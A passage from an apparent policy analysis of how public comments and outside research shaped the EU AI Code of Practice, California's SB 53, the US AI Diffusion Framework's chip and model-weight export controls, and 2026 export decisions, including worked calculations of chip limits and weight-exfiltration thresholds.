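Hugging Face, the company behind the main platform for sharing open models, objected to most of this list in its published comments on that draft (*EU AI Act*, 2024). It thought the biggest danger was careless commercial use on a huge scale. A model might wrongly deny people unemployment benefits, or AI-written code might cause an outage like the one in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. Hugging Face dismissed loss of control as speculative, and said automated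 research was not a risk in itself and could at most make other risks worse.

In the second draft, the drafters cut the list to five categories, and automated research was no longer one of them. They mentioned it instead as a capability that could contribute to "loss of human oversight", and explained that capabilities "are not risks in themselves". This is very close to what Hugging Face had asked for, and because the request was specific, the match is better evidence of influence than most. However, the drafters' note does not mention Hugging Face, and any careful reader could have spotted the same confusion between capabilities and risks. The company got little of its main request. The second draft lists major accidents and failures from relying on a few models only among additional risks that companies should consider.

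The drafters also published their criteria for selecting risks. One was whether major international documents, such as the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, recognised the risk. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the code's working group on technical safeguards, had also chaired that report. Five of the 13 drafters are credited as authors in its full edition, published in January 2025. This earlier research, which the drafters acknowledged as a source, probably influenced the list of risks more than any comment did, since the AI Office in effect chose a view of which risks matter when it chose the drafters.

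Hugging Face gave a less flattering explanation, that large developers would be easier to persuade to sign if the list followed the safety policies they had already written about the same risks. Both explanations can be true, because many of the same researchers had also influenced those policies.

The third draft kept cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control as risks that companies had to consider, but made considering illegal discrimination optional. Members of the European Parliament protested in a letter that accused the drafters of "completely reinterpreting and narrowing a legal text", according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that these lawmakers, some of whom had helped shape the Act, linked the weakening to lobbying by American technology companies and pressure from the Trump administration.

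The Act's definition of systemic risk supports both sides. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, which arguably excludes hiring bias because a fairly primitive model can already sort job applicants unfairly. But the definition also covers harm to fundamental rights that spreads at scale, and a single model behind thousands of hiring tools could spread the same bias through all of them. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, made a general case for rules on the model itself by comparing models to car engines, which regulators hold to a safety standard instead of separately certifying every car that uses them. Hugging Face doubted that this works for manipulation, which it considered too dependent on context to evaluate in the model alone. The engine comparison is more convincing for a flaw that every product inherits unchanged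 than for a harm that depends on how the customer uses the model.

The final text kept the four categories but also required companies to look for other risks. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, they do this through structured methods such as inventories, scenario analysis and consultation with experts. This partly meets the lawmakers' objection, so it counts as a matching change, though a company can still conclude that discrimination by its model is not a systemic risk. It is uncertain whether lobbying caused the shorter list. The list suited large developers, but the legal argument could also have led the drafters to it.

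### Access, conflicts of interest and haste

On 30 April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, published an investigation based on interviews and lobbying papers. According to Euronews (2025), they found that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" and had more access to the drafting than others. The European Writers' Council, which took part in the process, supported the complaint in *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025).

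The Commission has confirmed part of this. Model developers attended special workshops with the drafters in addition to the general meetings, and the first workshop took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft. The Commission explained that the code was mainly addressed to developers and that the AI Office was making the discussions transparent. The first reason has some merit, because often only the developer knows whether a proposed test is feasible. But a company can use the same meeting to argue for a weaker test, and campaigners who are not present cannot respond.

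In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, published in June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) made the more serious charge that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the process. No further public draft appeared between March and July, so if a company obtained a change in those months, other participants had no new text to comment on.

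Companies got some of what they wanted, as the second draft's notes on external testing show. The final text also gives whistleblowers less protection than earlier drafts did. Soder and Prović found that it only refers to the existing EU whistleblowing directive, which probably does not protect employees in the United States, where most of the leading developers are. But outside testing remained in every draft, even though developers had pressed for it to be voluntary.

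The same two campaign groups took a separate complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported their allegation that consultancies supporting the drafting for the Commission had conflicts of interest. The groups had raised the matter in April, and Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reported their claim that the Commission had not responded. The outcome of the complaint is unclear. By the AI Office's criteria, the 13 drafters had no financial interests of this kind, and they decided on the wording. But a consultancy that sorts or summarises hundreds of submissions could affect which ones the drafters notice, which is a good reason to apply the same criteria to it.

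The drafters largely accepted the criticism that they had rushed. They wrote in December that they had lacked the time for a more detailed proposal, and the final text came out on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline. The groups on systemic risk also had less legal expertise than the copyright group, whose leaders included two law professors, Alexander Peukert and Céline Castets-Renard. The AI Office provided legal advice to compensate. It also added a warning to the second draft that "systemic risk" had to mean the same thing for all developers, including those that did not sign the code, so parts of the list might belong in official guidelines instead.

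Large companies complained that the code asked too much. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, Meta wrote in a confidential paper in early 2025 that the second draft was "regulatory overreach" and a threat to innovation. The US mission to the EU also sent the Commission a letter opposing the code. The objection has some basis on external testing, because Article 55 does not mention outside testers and the drafters relied on their interpretation of Recital 114, part of the Act's explanatory introduction. The drafters were filling in duties the Act already imposed on most other points, so a company that found those duties excessive was objecting to the Act itself.

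### Signatures and legal force

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, approved the code in August 2025. OpenAI and Mistral had been among the first companies to say they would sign, and EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice* (2025) reports that three more of the largest companies signed. Anthropic also signed, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

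Signing the code is voluntary, but developers must meet their obligations under the Act whether or not they sign. Developers of models with systemic risk can rely on the code's safety chapter to do so, according to the European Commission (2025). A company that does not sign must demonstrate compliance another way, and Soder and Prović expect that it may face closer scrutiny. The drafters wrote in the second and third drafts that following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance.

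Soder and Prović write that the drafters expected only five to 15 companies to be covered, but that roughly 33 models exceeded the Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations in mid-2025. The gap is smaller than it looks, since one company often has several models.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, fine a company up to 3 percent of its annual worldwide turnover and, in extreme cases, have a model taken off the market. It is not yet clear whether the Commission has used any of these powers against a developer. Milder measures, such as requests for documents, can remain confidential, so outsiders may not learn about the first cases for some time.

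### California's expert report

California appointed its experts after a bill failed. In 2024 the state legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety precautions from developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, describes the bill as narrow and the opposition from much of the industry as intense. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting among other things that it singled out models by size and cost rather than by how people used them. He then asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment to report on how the state should govern AI.

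The California working group published a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 18 March 2025, with a feedback form, and the final version on 17 June. The report (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) set out eight principles and took no position on any bill. Legislators could therefore choose the parts they liked, whereas a company that signed the European safety chapter accepted all of its commitments.

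The two texts also had people in common. Rishi Bommasani was a vice-chair for the European code and a lead writer of the Californian report, and Anka Reuel also worked on both. Bengio and Anderljung reviewed the Californian draft. Any agreement between the code and the report is therefore weaker evidence of a consensus among researchers than agreement between two unconnected groups would be.

The working group received more than 60 submissions, with at least a quarter coming from each of academia, industry and civil society. A chapter of the final report summarises them without naming the commenters, and it includes many criticisms the group did not share. Some commenters thought, for instance, that the draft's comparisons with tobacco and fossil fuel companies were unfair because AI companies had been more cooperative about safety.

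In the same chapter, Bommasani and colleagues list their revisions and attribute them jointly to further review, the feedback and the rapid pace of change in the field. They thus credit the feedback with influencing the report as a whole, but readers can judge its influence on a single change only by comparing the comments with the new text.

The commenters who discussed compute thresholds, for example, all agreed that these had significant flaws, but some considered them necessary while others wanted the group to reject them more firmly. The final report was closer to the second position and criticized thresholds based only on training computation more strongly than the draft had. It added the problem of distillation to the familiar one of more efficient algorithms. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, and it is unclear whether the developer must count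 the computation used to train the model that produced those outputs.

On incident reporting, commenters complained that the draft did not define its key terms and warned about the cost to companies. The group put more emphasis on starting with a narrow definition, so that trivial reports would not make serious ones harder to find. Others had asked for more on whistleblowers, and the final version discusses protection for people who are not employees, such as contractors. It also acknowledges that the First Amendment's protection of free speech may limit what a state can force companies to disclose. Any of these changes could have come from the group's own reviewers, who included several law professors.

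### What reached SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, introduced a much smaller bill, SB 53, in January 2025. After the working group published its final report, he expanded the bill and presented the additions as based on the group's recommendations. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and most of it took effect in January 2026. The law's opening findings name the working group and repeat several of its principles. This is the clearest stated response to outside experts in any frontier AI law or rule so far.

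| Recommendation in the report | SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Make companies publish information about safety practices | Large developers publish a safety framework, and all frontier developers publish a report with each new model |
| Support evaluation by third parties and protect the evaluators | Large developers disclose how far outsiders took part; no duty to use them and no protection for them |
| Protect whistleblowers, with attention to non-employees | Protects employees whose work concerns the most serious risks |
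| Combine mandatory incident reports from developers with voluntary ones from users | Developers must report critical incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days; the public may report them too |
| Do not use training computation alone, and keep thresholds up to date | 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue; yearly review of the definitions from 2027 |

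SB 53 follows the report most closely on incident reporting. The report recommended a hybrid of mandatory and voluntary reporting, and SB 53 gives both developers and the public a way to report to the same office. The office will also publish anonymous summaries, which is similar to the report's proposal to share findings between agencies and companies.

Other matches between the report and SB 53 are weaker evidence of the report's influence. SB 53 already included whistleblower protections by the end of February 2025, before the working group released its draft, so the report cannot have been their source. SB 1047 would also have required written safety plans and incident reports. For these ideas, the report's contribution was probably political. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, and it was much harder for him to reject a bill that followed advice he had requested.

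SB 53 goes against the report in one respect. Bommasani and colleagues cautioned against thresholds based on general features of a company because a small firm can build a very influential model, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. Yet the law's strictest requirements apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A start-up with revenue of $400 million could train a model with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, three times the threshold, without having to publish a safety framework. Legislators evidently cared more about sparing small companies. Revenue is also easy to check, while Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged that the alternatives they preferred, tests of risk and measures of a model's impact, still had practical problems.

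The law is also weaker than the European code on outside testing. A developer in California only has to disclose whether outsiders took part, and may report that none did. Commenters had told the working group that third-party evaluation was immature and lacked standards, as developers had told the European drafters. In Europe this concern led to exemptions from the duty to use outside evaluators, a duty California did not create. Companies that signed the European code may need outside evaluators anyway, and can then describe the same tests in their California reports.

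When Bommasani and colleagues finished their report, New York legislators were considering a bill that combined published safety plans with annual outside audits. It became the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after she and legislators agreed on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

It is unclear whether California or New York has put implementing rules out for comment yet. SB 53 needs few, because its main duties apply directly. If an agency does propose rules, the states' administrative procedure acts normally require a comment period of at least 45 days in California and 60 in New York. Both periods are longer than participants in the European code had to comment on any of its drafts.

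## 2025: the AI Diffusion Framework and the control on model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published no draft of the AI Diffusion Framework, its most ambitious rule on frontier AI, whereas the drafters in Europe and California had published at least one. *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (BIS, 2025), an interim final rule published in the Federal Register, took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it, and comments were due the same day. On 13 May, under the new administration, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

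The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the framework in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). The framework extended chip licensing worldwide, placed the first export control on the weights of advanced closed models, and required security measures wherever companies stored those weights abroad.

### Chips for the rest of the world

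AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces most of the legal text. Exporters now needed a licence to send an upper-tier data-centre chip to any country, but how BIS treated the export depended on where the buyer was from. For 18 partner countries, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, an exception removed the need for a licence if the buyer signed a certificate. For China, Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, BIS would presume refusal, as before. Every other country got an allocation, and BIS would presume approval until the country had used it up, and then refuse.

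BIS counted chips by total processing performance (TPP), the speed measure from its 2023 rule. In a comment on the Diffusion Framework, the AI company Anthropic equated one of the limits, 26.9 million TPP, with 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That works out to about 15,800 TPP per H100, which can be used to convert the other limits roughly into H100s.

| Limit | TPP | In H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer's yearly purchases without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
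| One country's allocation, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same with assurances from its government | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| One company with a national authorisation, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| The same company in 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

The last two rows come from a separate route for data centres. A company headquartered almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries could apply for a national authorisation to build in one country. A company from the United States or a partner country could apply for a universal authorisation to build in most of the world, provided it kept most of its chips in the United States and partner countries. For example, an American cloud company with universal authorisation and 400,000 chips would have had to keep at least 200,000 in the United States and at least 300,000 in the United States and partner countries combined.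 It could have put no more than 28,000 in any other single country.

Chips under either authorisation did not count towards the host country's allocation, so the allocation mainly limited buyers without one. A country with an allocation of 50,000 chips could end up with several hundred thousand, as long as most of them belonged to companies that had accepted BIS's conditions.

One of these conditions resembles a proposal that Chaudhry, a researcher, had made in a comment to BIS three months earlier. An applicant for a national authorisation had to describe how it could verify that its chips had not left the country, and BIS gave "ping times to nearby secure servers" as an example. Chaudhry's location checks rely on the same delay measurement. His comment came first, but this does not show that BIS took the idea from it. He wanted the mechanism inside the chip, while BIS asked a data-centre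 operator to explain its own method, and engineers have long used network delays to estimate where a machine is.

### The weights test, step by step

BIS created a new entry on the Commerce Control List, 4E091, for the weights of advanced models. An exporter had to answer four questions.

1. Has anyone published the weights? If so, BIS did not control them.
2. Did training take at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations? If not, BIS did not control them.
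3. Did training take at least as many operations as it would take to match the best published model on widely used benchmarks? If not, BIS did not control them, even above 10<sup>26</sup>.
4. Who will hold the weights, and where? A company headquartered in the United States or a partner country could hold them in any of those countries without a licence. It could also store them elsewhere, outside the embargoed countries, if the facility met certain security conditions. For companies headquartered anywhere else, BIS would presume refusal.

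The second step used the same number as the earlier reporting rule, but BIS now tied it to security. This is closer to what Alstott of RAND had asked for in 2023, although BIS covered only weights abroad and he had also wanted them protected in the United States.

The third step set a compute threshold that would rise whenever anyone published a stronger model. If a developer would need 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to match the strongest published model, a closed model trained with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> would not be controlled, but one trained with 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> would be. Because the rule applied no matter who published the model, a Chinese company could have loosened the American control by publishing a good enough one.

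The reasoning behind the floor is close to the marginal-risk approach that NTIA had adopted in July 2024. Keeping a closed model out of a country achieves little if people there can already download a better one. The law firm Milbank's note *BIS Issues New Rule Expanding Controls on Export, Reexport and Transfer* (2025) attributes the exemption for open weights to the government's current judgement of their risks and benefits. NTIA, which is in the same department as BIS, had made such a judgement six months earlier, relying largely on public comments. Those comments could plausibly have influenced the framework through NTIA. However, NTIA's judgement counts only as an earlier source, since officials at BIS could have reached the same view on their own.

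The floor was harder to apply than it looks because BIS defined it by the operations "needed" to train an equally capable model, which depends on who trains it. Suppose an efficient developer publishes a model that took 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and a wasteful one spends 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> on a closed model that is slightly worse. Read literally, the rule controls the closed model, because the efficient developer has shown that 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> is enough. But BIS said in its press release that closed models "less powerful" than the best open ones were not controlled, which would exempt the closed model in this example.

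BIS also referred to an "aggregate" of benchmarks in one paragraph and an "average" in another, without naming the benchmarks in either. Any such average could hide the capabilities that matter most for security. BIS would not have controlled a closed model that was mediocre at essays and arithmetic but unusually good at designing viruses, if training it took fewer operations than the floor. Developers who were unsure could ask BIS for a ruling, which would have helped with individual models but would not have fixed this problem.

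BIS adapted a rule it already used for foreign factories to cover models trained abroad. Under that rule, the United States claims control over what a foreign plant makes if the plant runs on controlled American equipment. BIS treated a data centre full of controlled chips as the plant and the model weights as its product, and it included fine-tuned or compressed versions of the model. It also warned cloud companies that helping a firm from outside the partner countries train such a model was a red flag, and that they should ask whether the customer meant to export the weights.

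BIS did not restrict access to models over the internet. A customer in Brazil could still query a closed model, because its weights stayed on the developer's servers.

### The security conditions and RAND

The security conditions were in an annex for authorised data centres, and three of its paragraphs also applied to weights stored outside the partner countries. BIS took these paragraphs mostly from existing government standards. A data centre had to meet NIST's catalogue of security controls at the level the government requires for its own sensitive cloud systems, plus nine more controls. An accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. BIS also added parts of a Defense Department building standard, a ban on windows in the server area, advice on AI systems from the National Security Agency, and a guide to insider threats from the government's cybersecurity agency.

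The conditions written specifically for weights required companies to keep them on dedicated machines and limit how fast data could leave through any connection that gave access to them, even indirectly. If the permitted rate would let somebody extract the weights within six months, the connection had to be a narrow, well-defined interface, such as one that only returns answers to questions.

A model with 1 trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> bytes. Six months is about 1.58 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, so the rate that triggers the condition is

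2 × 10<sup>12</sup> / (1.58 × 10<sup>7</sup>) ≈ 127,000 bytes per second.

At roughly four bytes per token, the limit is about 32,000 tokens a second, which a chatbot would reach with a thousand simultaneous users each receiving 32 tokens a second. Any popular service would therefore have needed the narrow interface. The limit is a sensible defence because weights are so large that a thief who has broken into the server would need months to copy them out over a slow connection, which gives the defenders time to notice.

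RAND published a study on securing model weights in 2024, and its staff had reportedly sent the White House drafts for the executive order in 2023. BIS does not name RAND or any other outside research group in the annex, and it gives no source for the six-month figure. The study is at most a possible source, because it came out before the annex and dealt with the same problem. BIS could have taken most of the annex from the government standards it does name.

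BIS also relied on government sources for its account of the risks at the start of the preamble. It cited a threat assessment by the Director of National Intelligence and a Homeland Security report on AI and weapons of mass destruction, and twice referred to what "experts from across the U.S. government" had determined. Those agencies may well have read outside research, in which case it reached the rule indirectly and without its authors' names.

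### What the commenters said about the same limits

The Federal Register listed 67 comments two days after the deadline. Commenters disagreed most clearly about allowing one buyer to order up to 1,700 chips a year without a licence.

Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) asked BIS to lower this limit. An order of that size costs about $40 million, and Anthropic worried that smugglers would use shell companies to place several such orders. The concern is reasonable, because thirty shell companies could buy 51,000 chips a year, slightly more than a whole country's allocation, and none of these chips would count towards it. BIS applied the limit to a buyer's ultimate parent company, but a smuggler can evade this by hiding who owns a shell company. Anthropic did not propose a figure and left the choice to the four-agency committee that reviews buyers.

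The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) considered the same limit already outdated. Some of its members had nearly quadrupled the TPP of their products in two years. If that continued, 26.9 million TPP would cover 1,700 chips in 2025 but only about 425 in 2027, and ordinary data centres would start to need licences. Both arguments can be correct, because a fixed amount of computing power becomes less useful to an honest buyer as the industry advances, while its danger in a smuggler's hands depends on what else the smuggler can get. Each side also had an interest in the outcome, since the association's members sell the chips and Anthropic competes with foreign developers who want to buy them.

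They disagreed about the country groups too. The association wanted BIS to use its existing lists of low-risk countries, and complained that more than twenty NATO allies were missing from the partner list. The rule's list leaves out 19 of NATO's 32 members, so the association slightly overstated a reasonable point. It also objected that India and Luxembourg had the same allocation, and warned that a single large cloud company could use up a whole country's share. The warning is weaker, because a large American cloud company would probably have obtained a universal authorisation, and its chips would have counted towards the country's share only until BIS approved it.

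Anthropic wanted to keep the groups but let countries move up by signing agreements with the United States against smuggling. It wanted to require such an agreement before countries with a high risk of smuggling could host more than 50,000 chips from American companies. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy took a similar position in its *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework*. It argued that importing countries, including allies, should uphold American controls or face strict limits, and that chips should have location verification.

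The association's most specific complaint concerned unfinished chips. Under a separate rule published days later, BIS would presume that many unfinished wafers were advanced AI chips. A wafer may pass through several countries during production, and the association calculated that BIS would count it against each country's allocation. In its example, BIS would record 2.7 million TPP for chips with a real total of 0.9 million. BIS had corrected similar drafting errors after the 2022 rule, and in an ordinary year it would probably have corrected this one too.

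Commenters gave the weights less attention. The association did not mention them. Anthropic supported "appropriate export restrictions on certain model weights" but did not say which. IAPS explained that weights belong in a chip rule because someone who steals them gets the result of a huge training run without needing the chips. It called this a "compute shortcut".

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) came closest to identifying the problem with the moving floor. In its *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), MIRI supported the framework in general but asked BIS to change how it defined controlled models in relation to open-weight ones, and to account for algorithmic progress when updating such rules. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a related problem. A developer whose weights fell under American control could escape it by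 publishing them, so the rule gave some companies a reason to release weights that could never be recalled.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected to all limits on the spread of American models. It argued that worldwide use brings developers data for research and the revenue to repay about $1 trillion in planned investment. This argument is not very strong against the weights control, because BIS did not restrict internet access to closed models, and developers can collect both data and fees that way. It is stronger against the limits on chips, because customers far from a data centre get slower service and some governments insist on local hosting.

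Independent research reached the docket partly through these filings. Anthropic and IAPS both cited Epoch AI, the institute that BIS had footnoted in 2024, as evidence that export controls had held back Chinese developers. According to Anthropic, American laboratories had been increasing their training computation fivefold each year and Chinese laboratories threefold. But Anthropic dated the Chinese slowdown to late 2021, almost a year before the first major chip rule, so the controls cannot have started it, though they may have prolonged it.

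### Consultation, formal and informal

The Semiconductor Industry Association complained that the Biden administration had developed the framework "without formal industry consultation" and sent it to the White House budget office in its final days. Statements by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) don't contradict this. BIS wrote in the preamble that the changes followed "extensive U.S. government consideration", a phrase that does not mention companies. Its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* lists a press release, two officials' speeches and a briefing held on 15 January, when the rule was already in force (BIS, 2025). No official appears to have published an account of earlier meetings with chipmakers about the country limits.

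The word "formal" matters because some outsiders clearly knew what was coming. MacKenzie, in *ARI Urges Commerce to Release Strong Export Control Framework*, reports that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called on BIS to release the framework, apparently before it was public. The group already knew the framework's name and that it would restrict both advanced chips and closed weights. Regulatory reviewers in the budget office also hear from outside parties. In 2023, BIS had asked for public comment on cloud services and limits built into chips, so companies had been able to comment on related questions. But they do not seem to have had a chance to comment on the allocations, the list of partner countries or the weights test, so the association's complaint is fair on those points.

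BIS said it delayed compliance so that companies could study the rule and comment on it before they had to obey. But it set the comment deadline and the compliance date for the same day, so it could not have revised the rule after comments closed and before compliance began. The association noticed this and filed its comments 30 days early to give officials time for revisions.

### Comments to a new administration

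By then the officials who had asked for comments had left, and the comments in the docket passed to their successors. The successors had no attachment to the rule's text and no duty to respond to comments, since the export control law exempts BIS from notice-and-comment requirements. A commenter who had planned to correct details now had to persuade the new officials to keep the rule at all, or could try to shape whatever replaced it.

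In its filing, Anthropic credited the first Trump administration with laying the foundations of the chip controls and asked the second to keep the framework in force during any revision, arguing that a pause would let Chinese firms stockpile chips. The association quoted President Trump's January order on removing barriers to AI and asked for a "significant rethink". IAPS gave advice for a "strong, streamlined successor" to the framework. MIRI dated its response 14 May, a day after BIS dropped enforcement, and wrote that its points applied to export controls on AI in general.

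Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule and said it would publish a formal rescission and later a replacement. This outcome is much closer to what the association wanted than to what Anthropic wanted. But it is only weak evidence that the association's comment influenced BIS, because the framework was the previous president's and the new president had set a policy against burdensome AI rules in his first week. BIS also announced its decision two days before the comment period closed, so it cannot have waited to read every comment.

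The decision meant that BIS never had to answer the technical questions, including whether it would count a wafer three times and whether an efficient open model raised the floor. The White House did recommend exploring location checks in its AI Action Plan that July, as IAPS had advised. But the ping-time example had been in BIS's regulations for six months by then, so officials could have found the idea there without reading the docket.

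## 2026: export controls by letter and by immediate rule

In 2026 the US government made four decisions about exports of frontier AI and the chips it depends on. Only the last came with a comment period, and the rule was already in force when that period opened. By contrast, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had asked for comments on its AI Diffusion Framework before dropping it.

| Decision | Published text | When outsiders could comment |
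|---|---|---|
| Sales of H200 chips to China, 15 January | Final rule | No comment period |
| Draft chip rule, February to March | None | Only in meetings with White House reviewers, without a published draft |
| Letters to Anthropic, 12 and 26 June | None in the Federal Register | Never |
| Remote access to chips, 19 November | Interim final rule | Until 19 January 2027 |

### The H200 and China

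Until January, BIS presumed it would refuse a licence to sell upper-tier data-centre chips to China or Macau. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and similar or weaker chips. The H200 has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 16,000, more than three times the 4,800 that puts any data-centre chip in the upper tier.

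To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and exchange data with its memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. The second limit covers memory speed, which the 2023 thresholds ignored. The exporter must also certify, among other things, that:

- American customers will not have to wait longer for the chip, and factories will not divert capacity from them;
- total shipments of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed half of those to customers in the United States;
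- an independent American laboratory will test a sample of the chips before they leave the country;
- the buyer will screen its own customers, so that barred parties cannot use the chips remotely.

The 50% limit is generous for a popular chip. If American customers had received 600,000 units, Chinese customers could receive 300,000, six times what the 2025 framework would have allocated to a typical country outside the partner group over three years. The laboratory test guards against chips that perform better than their documents state. For chips made in Taiwan, the test also means a detour through the United States, because case-by-case review applies only to exports from there. BIS still applies a presumption of denial to the same chips if a company ships them directly from Taiwan to China.

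The rule took effect on the day of publication, and the notice gives no date for comments. BIS used the exemption in the export control law to issue the rule this way. Because BIS classed the rule as significant, outsiders could have asked to meet the White House reviewers, but they had no public draft to discuss.

A public draft would have helped with both small and large problems in the rule. BIS expected 100 more licence applications a year at 29.7 minutes each, which is nearly 50 hours, but it gave the total as 28.3. This apparent error is harmless. A more serious problem is that exporters must show that a foreign factory's capacity would not otherwise have gone to American orders, which may be known only to the factory's operator. Because the rule relaxed a restriction, a comment period would only have delayed sales, without the usual risk of stockpiling before a restriction takes effect.

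### A draft that never appeared

In February the government began White House review of another draft chip rule, and in March it withdrew the draft without publishing it. Companies could ask for a meeting during the review, but unless an official had told them what was in the draft, they had to guess what to object to.

BIS also abandoned its 2024 reporting rule, but the proposed text and docket are still public, so anyone who writes a similar rule can use METR's corrections. The withdrawn chip rule has no public text or docket, so outsiders cannot check whether the government reused parts of it in November, or whether somebody's objection stopped the rule.

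### Two letters to Anthropic

On 12 and 26 June BIS sent Anthropic letters requiring export licences for two models the company had already released. Researchers had reported a way to bypass the models' safeguards. They had no docket where they could submit comments, and the finding reached the agency through direct contact.

The government relied on the Export Control Reform Act's provision for interim controls and on BIS's rule about foreign military intelligence. The 2025 control on model weights was still in the regulations, though BIS did not enforce it. BIS could have revived that control or proposed a new one, but either would have applied to every developer and taken longer than issuing a letter.

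Nothing about the letters appeared in the Federal Register. This affects users as well as Anthropic, because a licence requirement on a released model can interrupt service to customers abroad until BIS decides whether to grant a licence. Without a published rule, users depend on what the company or an official chooses to say about what BIS was restricting, from what date and on what grounds.

President Trump signed an executive order on AI on 2 June, ten days before the first letter. The public has no right to comment on an executive order either, because the Administrative Procedure Act applies to agencies and not to the president. But the Federal Register publishes such orders, so people can read them and argue for changes afterwards.

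The case for secrecy is stronger for these letters than for any of the chip rules. A public comment explaining how to defeat a model's safeguards would also have informed attackers, who could have used the method during a 30-day comment period. Several commenters on the 2024 reporting rule wanted BIS to hear about such discoveries quickly and in confidence. BIS never finished that rule, so reporting them depended on researchers knowing whom to contact.

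A closed procedure has drawbacks too. Other researchers could not tell BIS whether the weakness was as serious as reported, whether a repair would be enough, or whether competing models had the same problem. A letter binds only its recipient, so a rival could have kept selling an equally weak model. BIS could have reduced these drawbacks by publishing the letters later without the technical details and then taking comments. It has done something similar with chips. Nvidia received a letter about its A100 and H100 in August 2022, and six weeks later BIS issued a public rule covering them, with a comment period.

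### Renting chips abroad

The fourth decision concerned the apparent ability of Chinese companies to rent the best American chips, which they could not lawfully buy. Researchers and companies had discussed this problem with BIS for years. As controls on sales to China tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Many of these chips went into data centres that sold computing time to Chinese companies.

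BIS had itself left this route open. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, traces it to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. BIS had reasoned that a company providing computing capacity exports nothing, because it does not ship any goods, software or technology to the user. This made sense for ordinary cloud services, but less so once the chip controls were meant to keep that computing power from China.

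The know-your-customer proposal of October 2023 had suggested a remedy from banking, in which cloud companies would verify who their large customers were. This would also close loopholes in the chip controls. The proposal noted that a provider can suspend a customer's access at any time, whereas a seller cannot take back a chip. BIS asked the public about cloud access that same month and proposed its own identity checks a few months later.

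In mid-January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which BIS had supported, by an overwhelming majority (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, 2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes that support as a sign that BIS thought it needed a new statute to regulate remote access. The bill was still not law in November, when BIS regulated remote access without it.

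### The data-centre test

The interim final rule took effect on 19 November. An exporter now needs a licence to send an advanced chip anywhere in the world if it knows the chip will go into a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Companies whose parent is based in one of these countries also count. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts the limit at about 750 H100 or H200 chips.

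A rough calculation shows what a customer could do below this limit. If each chip performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, 750 of them perform 7.5 × 10<sup>17</sup>. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take

10<sup>26</sup> / (7.5 × 10<sup>17</sup>) ≈ 1.3 × 10<sup>8</sup> seconds,

or more than four years at full theoretical speed. A run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations would take about five months. The limit therefore rules out training at the frontier on one such cluster but leaves room for fairly large models.

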